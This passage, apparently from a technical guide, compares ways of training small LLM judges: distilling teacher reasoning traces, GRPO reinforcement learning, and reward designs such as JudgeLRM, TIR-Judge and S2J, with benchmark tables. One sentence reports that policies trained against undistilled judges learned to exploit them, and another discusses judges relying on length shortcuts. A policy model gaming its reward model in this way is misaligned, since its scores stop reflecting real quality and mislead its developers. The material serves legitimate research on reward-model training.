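| Target token | Student's probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| names | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| wrong | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| concept | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| A (verdict) | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Total | | 4.71 |

The verdict accounts for 2% of the loss because it is easy to predict once the student has seen which answer the teacher criticised. The student has to choose between the answers at the first token, where it gives "B" a probability of 0.5, so it is guessing which one to criticise. If training raised the probabilities of "names", "wrong" and "concept" to 0.9 each and changed nothing else, the loss would fall from 4.71 to 1.11, but a student writing its own trace would still criticise the correct answer half the time.

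Real traces are much longer. The 8B reasoning judges that Liu and colleagues trained on high-effort traces wrote an average of 982 tokens of reasoning before a one-digit score, so the verdict is about 0.1% of the target, whereas in verdict-only fine-tuning it is nearly the whole target. A student trained on traces can therefore lower its loss a lot by learning the teacher's phrasing, layout and favourite criteria. Developers should choose the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) by its accuracy rather than its loss, measuring accuracy on held-out pairs with the student writing its own traces.

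The sum over tokens also gives long traces more weight. A 1,000-token solution to a maths problem counts five times as much as a 200-token comparison of two chat replies, so a set balanced by number of pairs can be mostly maths by number of tokens. One response is to concentrate training on the tokens that matter most for the reasoning. *Explain in Your Own Words* does this, arguing that imitating a teacher's entire output can overwhelm a small student.

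Researchers disagree about how much the content of a trace matters. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) trained models from scratch on problems with formally checkable solutions. Models trained on corrupted traces, whose steps were unrelated to the problem, did about as well as models trained on correct ones. Models trained only on correct traces still sometimes wrote invalid steps before a correct answer. In the Polish paraphrasing experiment described earlier, however, accuracy fell when the paraphrases introduced invalid steps. That experiment is closer to judge training because it fine-tuned an existing language model on ordinary text. Even so, a fluent trace is weak evidence that a distilled judge reached its verdict for the reasons given.

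### Training settings

The two main recipes differ greatly in how much training they use. An epoch is one pass through the training set, the batch size is the number of examples used for each parameter update, and the learning rate controls the size of each update.

| Recipe | Examples | Epochs | Batch size | Learning rate | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1, 7B | 8,700 | 1 | 128 | 0.000005 | about 70 |
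| RM-R1, 14B | 8,700 | 1 | 128 | 0.000003 | about 70 |
| RM-R1, 32B | 8,700 | 1 | 128 | 0.000002 | about 70 |
| Liu and colleagues, reasoning judges | 164,000 | 2 or 3 | 128 | 0.00001 | about 2,600 or 3,800 |
| Liu and colleagues, verdict-only judges | 164,000 | 1 or 2 | 128 | 0.00001 | about 1,300 or 2,600 |

RM-R1's distillation stage raised the 32B model's RewardBench score from 85.8 to 89.0 with only about 70 small updates, although some of that gain may come from the structured prompt. The training probably gets the model to apply what it already knows in the order the traces follow, since so few updates are unlikely to teach it much new knowledge.

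Liu and colleagues chose the number of epochs by testing checkpoints on a validation set. Reasoning judges kept improving for longer than verdict-only ones, perhaps because a trace contains more to learn than a single-digit verdict, which a model can soon start to memorise. An epoch took about 10 hours on eight A100 GPUs, so three epochs used roughly 240 GPU-hours. The team also warmed up the learning rate over the first 3% of training.

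Long traces use a lot of memory during training, so Chen and colleagues processed one example at a time on each GPU and accumulated gradients over a batch of 128. They also recomputed intermediate values instead of storing them, and moved the optimiser state out of GPU memory. None of this changes what the student learns, so a developer with fewer GPUs can use the same recipe, but training will take longer.

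For a first run with fewer than 10,000 traces, RM-R1's settings are a sensible starting point. A second epoch is worth running only if held-out accuracy is still rising at the end of the first.

### Starting from an instruct model or a reasoning model

A developer can start from an ordinary instruct model and train it on judging traces, or start from a model that already reasons at length. RM-R1 includes both kinds. The instruct versions start from Qwen2.5 models and learn from the 8,700 judging traces before reinforcement learning. The others start from DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, skip the judging traces, and go straight to reinforcement learning.

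DeepSeek made the R1-Distill models in January 2025. According to the newsletter TheSequence, the company used R1 to write about 800,000 worked solutions, including false starts and corrections, and filtered them for correctness and readability. It then fine-tuned existing open models on them: Qwen models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama models with 8 and 70 billion. It used no reinforcement learning on these student models. They learned to solve problems rather than to compare answers.

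The table gives the scores of the finished RM-R1 judges. The average covers RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, and the last two columns give scores on parts of RM-Bench.

| Size | Starting model | Average | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Maths | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Instruct | 73.9 | 85.2 | 70.2 | 66.4 | 67.0 | 66.6 |
| 7B | R1-Distill | 69.2 | 80.1 | 72.4 | 55.1 | 83.9 | 64.0 |
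| 14B | Instruct | 77.8 | 88.2 | 76.1 | 69.2 | 75.4 | 75.6 |
| 14B | R1-Distill | 79.6 | 88.9 | 81.5 | 68.5 | 90.5 | 71.8 |
| 32B | Instruct | 81.2 | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 80.2 | 75.3 |
| 32B | R1-Distill | 81.5 | 90.9 | 83.9 | 69.8 | 91.8 | 74.2 |

Which starting model scores higher overall depends on size. At every size, though, starting from R1-Distill gives better results on RM-Bench maths, by 12 to 17 points, while starting from the instruct model gives better results on RM-Bench chat and on RMB. Training on worked solutions is good practice for solving a maths problem before judging the answers to it. It helps less in deciding whether a cautious reply to a medical question is better than a thorough one, because that depends on knowing what people value, which is described in the rubrics of the judging traces.

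At 7B, the instruct start beats the R1-Distill start largely because of RMB, where it leads by 11.3 points. The gap is widest on RMB's harmlessness lists, where the instruct start scores 60.8 and the R1-Distill start 42.9. At 14B, the overall RMB gap shrinks to 0.7 points. The larger R1-Distill model apparently learned most of what it needed about preferences from reinforcement learning on labelled pairs.

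This comparison can't show how much the judging traces contributed, because the two groups also had different prompts and different amounts of reinforcement learning data (64,000 pairs for the instruct models and the full set of about 72,000 for the others). Some of the 7B judge's weakness on chat and safety may also come from its base model rather than from a lack of judging traces. DeepSeek built its 7B model on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba had specialised for mathematics, but built its 14B and 32B models on general-purpose Qwen2.5 models.

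Chen and colleagues present the instruct route as data-efficient because 8,700 examples gave results close to those from 800,000. That comparison is fair, but a developer who downloads an R1-Distill model doesn't have to generate the 800,000 solutions. For that developer, starting from the reasoning model is cheaper because it needs no teacher traces, though it depends on reinforcement learning to teach the judging.

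The best choice depends on the requests the judge will handle. For mostly maths and logic, a reasoning model is the better starting point, even at 7B. For chat and safety, an instruct model fine-tuned on judging traces is better, and clearly so at 7B. Distilling judging traces into a model that already reasons combines the two approaches. Liu and colleagues did this with Qwen3 models, and it is probably the best default for a new project. RM-R1 includes no such judge, so its results can't show how much the combination would add.

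### How small the student can be

Larger students gain more from this training. Chen and colleagues trained instruct judges at 7B, 14B and 32B and found that their relative improvement over the untrained models rose roughly linearly with size. They extrapolated to 3B and 72B, but three points from one model family are too few to support either forecast. The improvements also include the effect of reinforcement learning, so they don't isolate the effect of the traces.

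A 4B student can still make a useful judge. After both training stages, the reasoning judges of Liu and colleagues scored 85.9 at 4B and 89.3 at 8B for agreement with gpt-oss-120b, the model they had learned from. Before any fine-tuning, the 4B and larger Qwen3 models judged better with their reasoning mode on, but the 1.7B model did not. Liu and colleagues looked at its outputs and found that it often skipped the reasoning even with the mode on, so its scores alone can't show whether reasoning helps a judge that small.

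Good traces can also make a very small model worse. Kim, Seo and Lee (2025), in *In Their Own Words*, fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on R1's solutions to 1,000 hard problems, mostly in maths and science. Its average accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 25.95% to 20.64%. They traced the damage to tokens that the student considered very unlikely, and designed a way of writing traces that avoids them:

1. The teacher proposes the next token.
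2. The student computes its own probability for that token.
3. If the probability is at least 1%, the token stays. Otherwise, the student's own choice replaces it.
4. The teacher continues from the resulting text, and the process repeats to the end of the trace.

The researchers generated up to 16 traces per problem and kept a correct one. The student replaced only 0.64% of the tokens. The replaced tokens, which were unlikely under the student model, were often connecting words at points where the reasoning could branch. The reasoning in the finished traces was about as complex as R1's.

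| Traces used to train Qwen3-0.6B | Tokens below 1% probability | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | 25.95 |
| Written by R1 | 6.70% | 20.64 |
| Written by a 7B teacher | 2.98% | 20.34 |
| Written by the student | 0.00% | 25.80 |
| Student proposes, teacher filters | 0.72% | 20.88 |
| Teacher proposes, student filters at 0.3% | 2.02% | 24.45 |
| Teacher proposes, student filters at 1% | 0.09% | 27.21 |

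In Kim and colleagues' results, the share of unlikely tokens tracks failure only loosely, though they call it the strongest predictor. Traces with 0.72% of such tokens did more harm than traces with 2.02%. The R1 set also had more training text, with 1,000 full solutions, while the best filtered set had 180 plus the first 128 tokens of attempts at the remaining problems. All the students went through their data 15 times, compared with once for RM-R1, and this repetition may have made the harm worse.

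The largest single loss was on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions with four options each. The student trained on R1's traces scored 12.9%, about half of what guessing would give, which suggests that many of its outputs contained no answer. This benchmark alone accounts for more than half of the drop in the average, so the student may have lost less reasoning ability than that drop suggests and mostly become worse at finishing its answers.

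Whether R1's traces helped depended on the student's size. They lowered Qwen3-1.7B's score from 39.3% to 34.7% but raised Qwen3-4B's from 43.1% to 45.0%. In this model family, a strong teacher's traces therefore start to help somewhere between 1.7B and 4B. Traces tailored to the 1.7B model raised its score to 41.8%, while traces tailored to the 0.6B model lowered it to 34.8%, so a developer who changes the student may need to generate new traces.

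*Reasoning Traces Tailored for Small Models* gives a later abstract of what appears to be the same work, with the method renamed Interleaved-Policy Distillation (IPD). The abstract reports a larger gain for Qwen3-0.6B, from 24.55 to 29.72 over seven benchmarks. Changing the text during generation worked better than discarding difficult traces or leaving tokens out of the loss. Two other methods share the initials IPD. *Interpolated Policy Distillation* (2026) blends the teacher's and student's probabilities for each token. In *Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify* (2026), the two models take turns writing and check each other's tokens.

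Other studies also find that the strongest teacher is not always the best one. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), models learned more from traces they had written themselves than from R1's. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites earlier findings that small students learn better from short solutions and that even a little long training data can sharply reduce their performance.

An 8B student can have these problems too. In *The Quest for Efficient Reasoning*, Zhang, Khan and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on traces from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and tested it on seven sets of text problems. It averaged 41.8%, while the original model averaged 45.9% when prompted to think step by step. Training on several different traces per question raised the average to 57.6%, but that training set was larger, so the gain may come from quantity as well as variety. A judge developer could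 try keeping several correct traces per pair.

None of these problem-solving experiments involved preference judging, where traces are often shorter and a verdict is easier to reach than a competition answer. Kim and colleagues' method also requires the teacher and student to share a tokenizer and run together, so it isn't practical with a closed teacher. A developer can still use its diagnostic by running the student once over a few hundred traces to see which tokens it assigns low probability. Reading the least probable passages may reveal notation or habits that a different prompt to the teacher would remove.

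For most projects, a model with 4B to 8B parameters is a reasonable first student. A model below 2B is worth trying only if the judge has to run on very limited hardware. In that case, the developer should check whether the traces helped by comparing the fine-tuned model with the original.

### Outputs that never reach a verdict

A judge fine-tuned on traces can reason sensibly most of the time but sometimes fail to stop. Liu and colleagues found that 5 to 10% of their judges' outputs after supervised fine-tuning were malformed, for example because the judge repeated itself or never stopped writing. They then used reinforcement learning that penalised outputs without a valid score, which cut the rate to below 1%. They report that better formatting was the main improvement from that stage.

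One likely cause is a mismatch between training and use. During supervised fine-tuning, the student always predicts the next token from the teacher's text. In use, it continues its own text, and one odd phrase may put it in a situation that no training example covered. Small risks add up over a long trace, so long traces need more care. If each token had a 0.01% chance of starting a loop, 9% of 982-token traces would fail, compared with 2% of 200-token traces and 0.4% of 43-token traces. Real failures won't be this regular.

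Small students appear to be more prone to repetition. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on traces from DeepSeek-R1 led to more repetition than fine-tuning on much shorter ones from Gemini. In a 1.5B model trained on the DeepSeek-R1 traces, repetition caused over 60% of the wrong answers.

Malformed outputs can distort a comparison between judges. If a judge is right on 85% of the pairs it finishes but fails to finish 8%, its accuracy is 78% when missing verdicts count as errors. Dropping the unfinished pairs gives 85% but hides the failures. Reporting the accuracy and the failure rate separately is best. In policy training, a 5 to 10% failure rate on the 320,000 judgments in the earlier example would leave 16,000 to 32,000 answers without a score.

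Endless outputs also waste compute because they run until they hit the length limit. With a 4,096-token limit and 982 tokens for a normal trace, failed outputs would use about a quarter of all generated tokens at an 8% failure rate.

Some of these failures can be prevented before reinforcement learning. Every training target should include the end token. A trace cut off at the length limit lacks one, so it teaches the student to keep writing. Consistent section markers also help. In *Hint Tuning*, replacing the meaningful tags in a trace with arbitrary words made little difference, but removing the markers altogether sharply reduced performance. At inference, the program can stop the judge once it gives a verdict and retry if it gives none. One retry would reduce an 8% failure rate to about 0.6% if failures were independent, but they probably cluster on the same difficult inputs, so the real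 benefit will be smaller.

### Losing the ability to reason

Training on decisions alone can damage a model's existing reasoning. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, tested this with Qwen3-8B on a task in which an assistant follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. The original model had a macro-F1 of 0.536 with reasoning on. They then fine-tuned it on the decision token only. The new model reached 0.620 with reasoning off, the best result of their own models at that size, but only 0.367 with reasoning on. Prompting it to reason did not repair the damage.

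A larger model fared better. After the same kind of training, Qwen3-30B scored 0.713 with reasoning off and 0.562 with it on. The original 30B model had scored only 0.494 with reasoning on, so its reasoning mode had improved, though by less than its direct answers. Mendi and Bent nevertheless describe this result as the same degradation.

Mendi and Bent also tried to preserve the model's reasoning during training. The 8B model first wrote its own trace, and the loss was then applied only to the final decision. The model kept reasoning in about 99% of cases, but its decisions did not improve. They had used only traces that already led to the right decision, because they wanted to avoid justifications written to fit a known answer. This left the model little to learn. The toy trace has the same problem. Once the text says that B names the wrong concept, the verdict "A" already has a probability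 of 90%, and more training on that token does not help the student notice the error.

Their task is a yes-or-no decision about when to speak, and speaking was the right choice at only 13% of the moments, so the exact losses may not carry over to preference judging. The risk still matters to a developer who plans to add verdict-only examples to a set of reasoning traces, because these examples may teach the student to skip the reasoning. If the project needs both a fast judge and a reasoning judge, fine-tuning a separate copy of the model for each is safer. For the reasoning copy, the developer should track how often the trace is empty or unusually short at each checkpoint, and test the same pairs with reasoning on and off. If the accuracy is the same either way, the judge may no longer be using its reasoning.

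## Adding reinforcement learning, or using it without distillation

Some developers train the judge on the teacher's reasoning traces and then apply reinforcement learning, while others use reinforcement learning alone. Their results differ on how much the traces help when reinforcement learning is also used.

### One step of training

Most of these projects use GRPO, the algorithm behind the reasoning judges of Liu and colleagues, or a close variant. For each pair, the judge writes a group of $G$ judgments, with enough randomness in the sampling that they differ. For RM-R1, Chen and colleagues sample seven. Judgment $i$ earns a reward $R_i$ of +1 for a correct verdict or −1 for a wrong one. GRPO then converts each reward into an advantage:

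$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Suppose the judge gets the Schrödinger's cat pair right in five of its seven attempts. The mean reward is (5 − 2)/7, or 0.43, and the standard deviation is 0.90. Each correct judgment has an advantage of 0.63 and each wrong one −1.58. Other groups give different values:

| Correct judgments out of 7 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
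|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.45 | −0.41 |
| 3 | 1.15 | −0.87 |
| 5 | 0.63 | −1.58 |
| 6 | 0.41 | −2.45 |
| 7 | 0 | |

Training raises the probability of tokens in judgments with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative advantage, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Rarer outcomes get larger advantages, so a lone correct judgment counts six times as much as each wrong one in its group. When all seven verdicts are the same, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair. If a judge has a 90% chance of being right on each attempt, this happens in 48% of its groups. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, leaves such pairs out.

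Every token in a judgment gets the same advantage, including those in a false remark that precedes a correct verdict. A judge that only guesses will get exactly five of seven judgments right on 16% of pairs, so it takes many pairs to distinguish useful habits from accidental ones.

The full objective limits how far one batch can move the judge. Token $t$ of judgment $i$ earns the credit

$$c_{i,t} = \min\!\left(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\right)$$

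where $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the judge sampled it. GRPO averages the credit over the tokens of each judgment, then over the group, and subtracts a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for drift from the starting checkpoint. With RM-R1's $\epsilon$ of 0.2, a token in a correct judgment that had a probability of 0.50 earns credit for rising to 0.60 and none beyond that. RM-R1 sets $\beta$ to 0.001, while Liu and colleagues found that the drift penalty did not help and removed it.

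Averaging over the tokens within each judgment makes the objective penalize each token less when a wrong judgment is long. Each token in a wrong 1,000-token trace gets a fifth of the penalty it would get in a wrong 200-token trace. DAPO avoids this by giving every token in the group equal weight.

Generating all these judgments takes a lot of compute. One pass over RM-R1's 64,000 pairs requires 448,000 judgments. Liu and colleagues needed about 20 hours on 32 A100 GPUs for every 100 training steps, and their best checkpoints came after 100 to 200 steps. Reaching those checkpoints therefore took about 640 to 1,280 GPU-hours, compared with about 240 for three epochs of distillation.

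### Does imitation leave shortcuts in place?

Chen and colleagues argue that a distilled student can keep relying on a shortcut that reinforcement learning would remove. In their short proof, two features of a pair of answers predict its label. The robust feature, such as which answer is correct, always matches the label, while the trivial feature, such as which answer is longer, usually matches it.

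Let $\delta$ be the share of all pairs on which the two features disagree, and $\varepsilon$ the share among the pairs that survive filtering for good traces. If filtering keeps a fraction $\alpha$ of the pairs, and the features disagree on a fraction $d$ of the discarded ones, then

$$\delta = \alpha\varepsilon + (1-\alpha)d, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta - \varepsilon = (1-\alpha)(d-\varepsilon)$$

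The lemma follows directly. If disagreements are more common among discarded pairs than among kept ones, $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $\delta$.

Suppose the longer answer is worse in 1,000 of 10,000 pairs. The teacher misjudges 2,500 pairs, including 700 of those 1,000, and the developer discards all 2,500 from the distillation data. In the remaining 7,500 pairs, the longer answer is worse in 300, or 4%. A student that always picks the longer answer would therefore be wrong on 4% of the distillation pairs but on 10% of the full set used for reinforcement learning, so it gains more from abandoning this shortcut under reinforcement learning.

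The lemma's algebra is right, but its assumptions fit RM-R1 poorly. The lemma assumes that the developer discards the teacher's failures, whereas RM-R1 had o3 rewrite them, so its distillation set should contain about as many misleading pairs as its source data. Chen and colleagues add that a finite trace set may miss rare disagreements altogether. But 8,700 traces would have an even chance of missing them all only if disagreements occurred at a rate of about 1 in 12,500, and length bias is far more common than that.

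The proof also assumes that reinforcement learning explores a wider environment. A judge in training samples new judgments, but the pairs it compares still come from a fixed dataset, so shortcuts like the leaked formatting marker in the Skywork data would remain. Wrong labels can do similar damage. If annotators preferred longer answers regardless of quality, the judge learns from the reward to prefer them too.

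One of RM-R1's own experiments suggests a different explanation. Chen and colleagues continued training the distilled 32B judge on the full dataset in two ways. Fine-tuning on verdicts alone gave an average of 77.8 over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, while reinforcement learning gave 81.2. Both runs could learn from the misleading pairs, so a difference in their frequency can't explain the gap. A likelier cause is that the judge kept practising its reasoning during reinforcement learning but not during verdict-only training.

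A simpler version of the argument is better supported. Reinforcement learning should add most when the labels are better than the teacher's verdicts, because it pushes the student towards the labels, while imitation teaches the student to reproduce the teacher, mistakes included. RM-R1's labels came from outside datasets, and reinforcement learning raised the distilled 32B judge's average from 79.2 to 81.2. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the teacher's scores were also the labels, and reinforcement learning helped mainly by fixing malformed outputs.

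### How much distillation adds in RM-R1

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in several ways and tested each version on RewardBench.

| Training | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, plain prompt | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, rubric prompt | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
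| Reinforcement learning, rubric prompt with task sorting | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning with the same prompt | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

The paper concludes that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, but reinforcement learning accounted for 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained. The structured prompt added 1.3 points and distillation only 0.6.

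That last gain comes entirely from the Chat section, which has 358 pairs. The score there rose 3.0 points, or about 11 pairs, which mostly restored what the model had lost during reinforcement learning. The average over the other three sections fell from 90.2 to 90.1. With test sections of this size, the sampling error on each overall score is about 0.6 points, as large as the gain.

The 0.6-point difference doesn't measure the full value of the traces, since distillation without reinforcement learning scored 89.0, 3.2 points above the untrained model. The two methods produce much of the same improvement, so whichever comes second appears to add little. RewardBench also leaves a 32B model little room to improve, and Chen and colleagues expected distillation to matter most for weaker models, which may never produce a good rubric by chance. They did not repeat the ablation at 7B, where they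 would expect a larger effect.

Training was also steadier after distillation. In a pair of runs with 14B models, the undistilled judge's traces grew longer as it learned to reason, but its reward dropped sharply near the end. The distilled judge's traces started longer, shrank, then grew again, while its reward rose smoothly. Saving checkpoints and selecting one on held-out pairs could avoid most of the harm from a late collapse, but not the wasted computing time.

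### Learning to match a particular teacher

Liu and colleagues trained smaller Qwen3 judges with and without distillation and measured their agreement with gpt-oss-120b, which supplied both the traces and the labels.

| Training | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 85.94 | 89.34 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 85.10 | 85.99 |

The distilled judge beats the undistilled one by 0.84 points at 4B and by 3.35 at 8B, because doubling the model's size helped the distilled judge much more. If distillation mainly helped weaker models, one would expect the gap to shrink with size. Perhaps the 8B student was better able to use the detail in the long traces, but with one run per setting the pattern could be noise.

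The setup favours distillation in that the students learn to predict one model's scores, and that model's traces show how it arrives at them. A score of 6 alone doesn't show whether the model marked a response down for a missed instruction or a factual error. Labels from many annotators don't come from a single line of reasoning, so one teacher's traces may help less there. The Qwen3 models could already reason at length, so even the undistilled judges did not have to learn reasoning from scratch.

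Agreement scores understate the difference between distilled and undistilled judges when the judges are used to train policies. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, policies trained with undistilled judges learned to exploit them, and the policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b stayed low.

### JudgeLRM: reinforcement learning on GPT-4's scores

Chen and colleagues (not the RM-R1 team) trained JudgeLRM from Qwen2.5 instruct models, using GRPO on the JudgeLM training set. They used no teacher traces, but the labels were GPT-4's scores, so the judges still learned from a stronger model.

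The reward is more detailed than a simple match. The judge earns 1 point for correct formatting, 2 for ranking the answers correctly, up to 1 for being close to GPT-4's scores, and 0.2 for separating the answers at least as widely as GPT-4 did. A wrong ranking costs 1.5 points. If GPT-4 gave the answers 8 and 4, the rewards work out as follows:

| Judge's scores | Reward |
|---|---|
| 8 and 4 | 4.2 |
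| 9 and 4 | 3.8 |
| 6 and 5 | 3.0 |
| 4 and 8 | −0.5 |

The terms for closeness and separation helped on PandaLM, a test set with human labels. Without them, the 7B judge's F1 score fell from 75.1 to 70.4. Adding a bonus for reasoning longer than 120 tokens also lowered the score, from 75.1 to 71.3.

JudgeLRM beat fine-tuned judges of the same size by 7.1 points at 7B and 6.0 at 3B. At 7B, its advantage was larger on topics where more of the judgments required reasoning. It gained nothing on office software, where 7% of judgments required reasoning, and 4.5 points on entertainment, where 29% did. But the fine-tuned judges gave their scores before their explanations, as JudgeLM does, so the comparison shows the value of reasoning before the verdict and doesn't show that reinforcement learning beats distilled reasoning.

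The results also transferred poorly. In RM-R1's tests, JudgeLRM scored 75.2 on RewardBench, while Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, measured 79.1 for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The prompts differed, so the gap is not exact, but JudgeLRM shows no sign of improvement. Its training pairs are a likely reason. In one PandaLM example, the judge compares a rambling, repetitive history of the United States with a tidy list of dates. Training on such obvious contrasts may do little to help a judge detect small errors, such as a single wrong word.

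### TIR-Judge: a fuller test of training without a teacher

*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents the best case for omitting the teacher. Its judge, TIR-Judge, can write and run Python code as it reasons, then use the result. In one example, the request is for a letter written entirely in capitals with at least 40 Os. TIR-Judge counted 58 Os in answer A and 60 in answer B, found lower-case letters in B, and chose A. The untrained Qwen3-8B, counting without code, found 23 Os in A and 20 in B, and chose B because it mistakenly treated 20 as the larger number.

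A correct verdict gets a reward of 1 if the format and code are also in order, and 0.1 otherwise. A wrong verdict gets 0. On safety and general helpfulness requests, the judge gets the full reward only if it runs no code, which discourages unnecessary tool calls.

Xu and colleagues trained two versions at 4B and 8B on about 26,000 preference pairs. The distilled version first learned from about 10,000 correct traces by Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google's smaller and faster model of 2025, and then went through reinforcement learning. The undistilled version, TIR-Judge-Zero, used its own traces in a repeating cycle:

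1. Reinforcement learning produces a first judge.
2. That judge writes four traces for each training example.
3. The developers keep one trace that has the right verdict and working code, preferring short traces with few tool calls.
4. They fine-tune the original model on these traces and apply reinforcement learning again.

The table compares the two versions on RewardBench and on the average of six benchmarks, including RewardBench. The other five are RM-Bench, JudgeBench and tests of factual correctness, instruction following and code.

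| Judge | RewardBench, distilled | RewardBench, undistilled | Average, distilled | Average, undistilled | Undistilled leads on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B pointwise | 76.6 | 77.3 | 67.8 | 69.6 | 6 of 6 |
| 8B pointwise | 81.0 | 81.4 | 71.2 | 70.5 | 1 of 6 |
| 4B pairwise | 87.7 | 86.7 | 75.2 | 76.4 | 4 of 6 |
| 8B pairwise | 87.9 | 89.1 | 76.7 | 76.5 | 3 of 6 |

The undistilled version is better by one to two points at 4B and about equal to the distilled version at 8B. Its 0.7-point lead on RewardBench at 4B pointwise means little by itself, because the untrained 4B model with the same tools scored 78.4, higher than both trained versions. The other benchmarks are more informative. On CodeJudgeBench, which tests how well models judge code, training raised the 4B pointwise score from 18.0 to 59.9 with distillation and to 61.5 without it.

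The distilled judges were better at instruction following but worse at maths, a trade-off the averages don't show. On RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of several answers, the distilled 8B version scored 58.1 on instruction following and 72.7 on maths, compared with 45.6 and 84.1 for the undistilled version. The 4B versions showed the same pattern. The students apparently learned from Gemini's traces to check instructions carefully, but also picked up worse habits for maths than they developed by themselves.

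Gemini was also a weak teacher for pointwise judging. With tools, it scored lower than the undistilled 8B judge on all six benchmarks. Since the judge could surpass Gemini through reinforcement learning alone, it had less to learn from Gemini than RM-R1's Qwen2.5 models had to learn from o3.

Despite its name, TIR-Judge-Zero includes supervised fine-tuning, on selected traces of its own rather than a teacher's. Xu and colleagues found that this fine-tuning gave only modest gains without reinforcement learning, so the reinforcement learning was essential. TIR-Judge-Zero also went through several rounds of reinforcement learning, while the distilled version seems to have had one, so some of TIR-Judge-Zero's advantage at 4B may come from the extra training.

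### Rewarding the solution as well as the verdict

A model can solve a problem and still misjudge the answers to it. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of $y = 3f(2x) + 1$, and the task is to find a point on $y = f(x)$ and add its coordinates. Substitution gives $f(8) = 2$, so the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved this correctly when asked directly. When asked to judge two answers, it chose the one that gave 4 and criticised the other for using (8, 2).

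Across three sets of questions with checkable answers, the same model misjudged 37.3% of the problems it could solve. A reward for the verdict alone does little to discourage this, because it does not depend on the judge's own solution. S2J splits the reward, giving 0.5 for a correct verdict and 0.5 for a correct solution written before it. For requests with no single right answer, an 8B scalar reward model scores the judge's own attempt. The attempt earns 0.5 if the reward model ranks the two given answers correctly and scores the attempt closer to the better answer than to the worse one.

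| Reward | Accuracy on checkable questions | Accuracy on human preferences | Solved but misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained 7B model) | 56.7 | 60.4 | 37.3 |
| Solution only | 53.4 | 52.5 | 44.5 |
| Verdict only | 62.5 | 62.7 | 30.4 |
| Both | 65.5 | 64.3 | 21.1 |

S2J, which rewards both the solution and the verdict, beats rewarding the verdict alone by 3.0 points on checkable questions and 1.6 on human preferences. Rewarding only the solution made the model a worse judge, so S2J does not work simply by giving the model more maths practice.

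The S2J judge averaged 72.7 over four benchmarks with 20,000 training pairs and no teacher traces. The RM-R1 judge built on the same 7B instruct model averaged 71.3 with distillation and about 73,000 pairs. This is good evidence that a well-designed reward can make up for missing traces at 7B. But Sun and colleagues overstate the method's independence when they call it self-evolving, because it needs known answers for the maths and knowledge questions and a scalar reward model trained on a lot of preference data.

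### Learning from the judge's own mistakes

Reinforcement learning that generates new traces throughout training requires a lot of engineering. EvalPlanner, introduced in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025), generates them in batches instead. The judge first writes five evaluation plans for a request without seeing the answers. It then carries out each plan eight times, four in each answer order. Each execution becomes a good example if its verdict is right and a bad one if it is wrong.

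Training starts with supervised fine-tuning on the good examples. Two rounds of direct preference optimization (DPO) then make the good trace in each pair more probable relative to the bad one. The method doesn't use a larger teacher.

In an ablation on RewardBench, the untrained model scored 84.0. Fine-tuning on verdicts alone raised the score to 86.2, and fine-tuning on the model's own correct traces raised it to 86.8. Adding DPO, which contrasts good traces with bad ones, raised it to 90.5 and accounted for most of the gain. Fresh traces also helped: a single DPO round on 22,000 pairs gave 92.5, while splitting the pairs into two rounds, with new traces from the improved model in the second, gave 93.9.

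These are 70-billion-parameter Llama models. They are weak evidence about small judges because a 4B model, unlike a 70B one, may not write enough good traces to learn from. Even at 70B, the gains were uneven. On JudgeBench, the version built on Llama 3.3 rose from 48.6 to 56.6, but the one built on Llama 3.1 rose only from 50.3 to 50.9.

In *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on just 707 traces from DeepSeek-R1 before reinforcement learning. For these traces, they chose accurately labelled pairs that covered varied topics and that the judge had got wrong at least once in three attempts. The table gives RewardBench scores for the models whose reinforcement learning used pairs from HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset.

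| Model | Prompted to reason | After 707 traces | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.5 | 80.0 | 85.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.8 | 76.5 | 84.1 |

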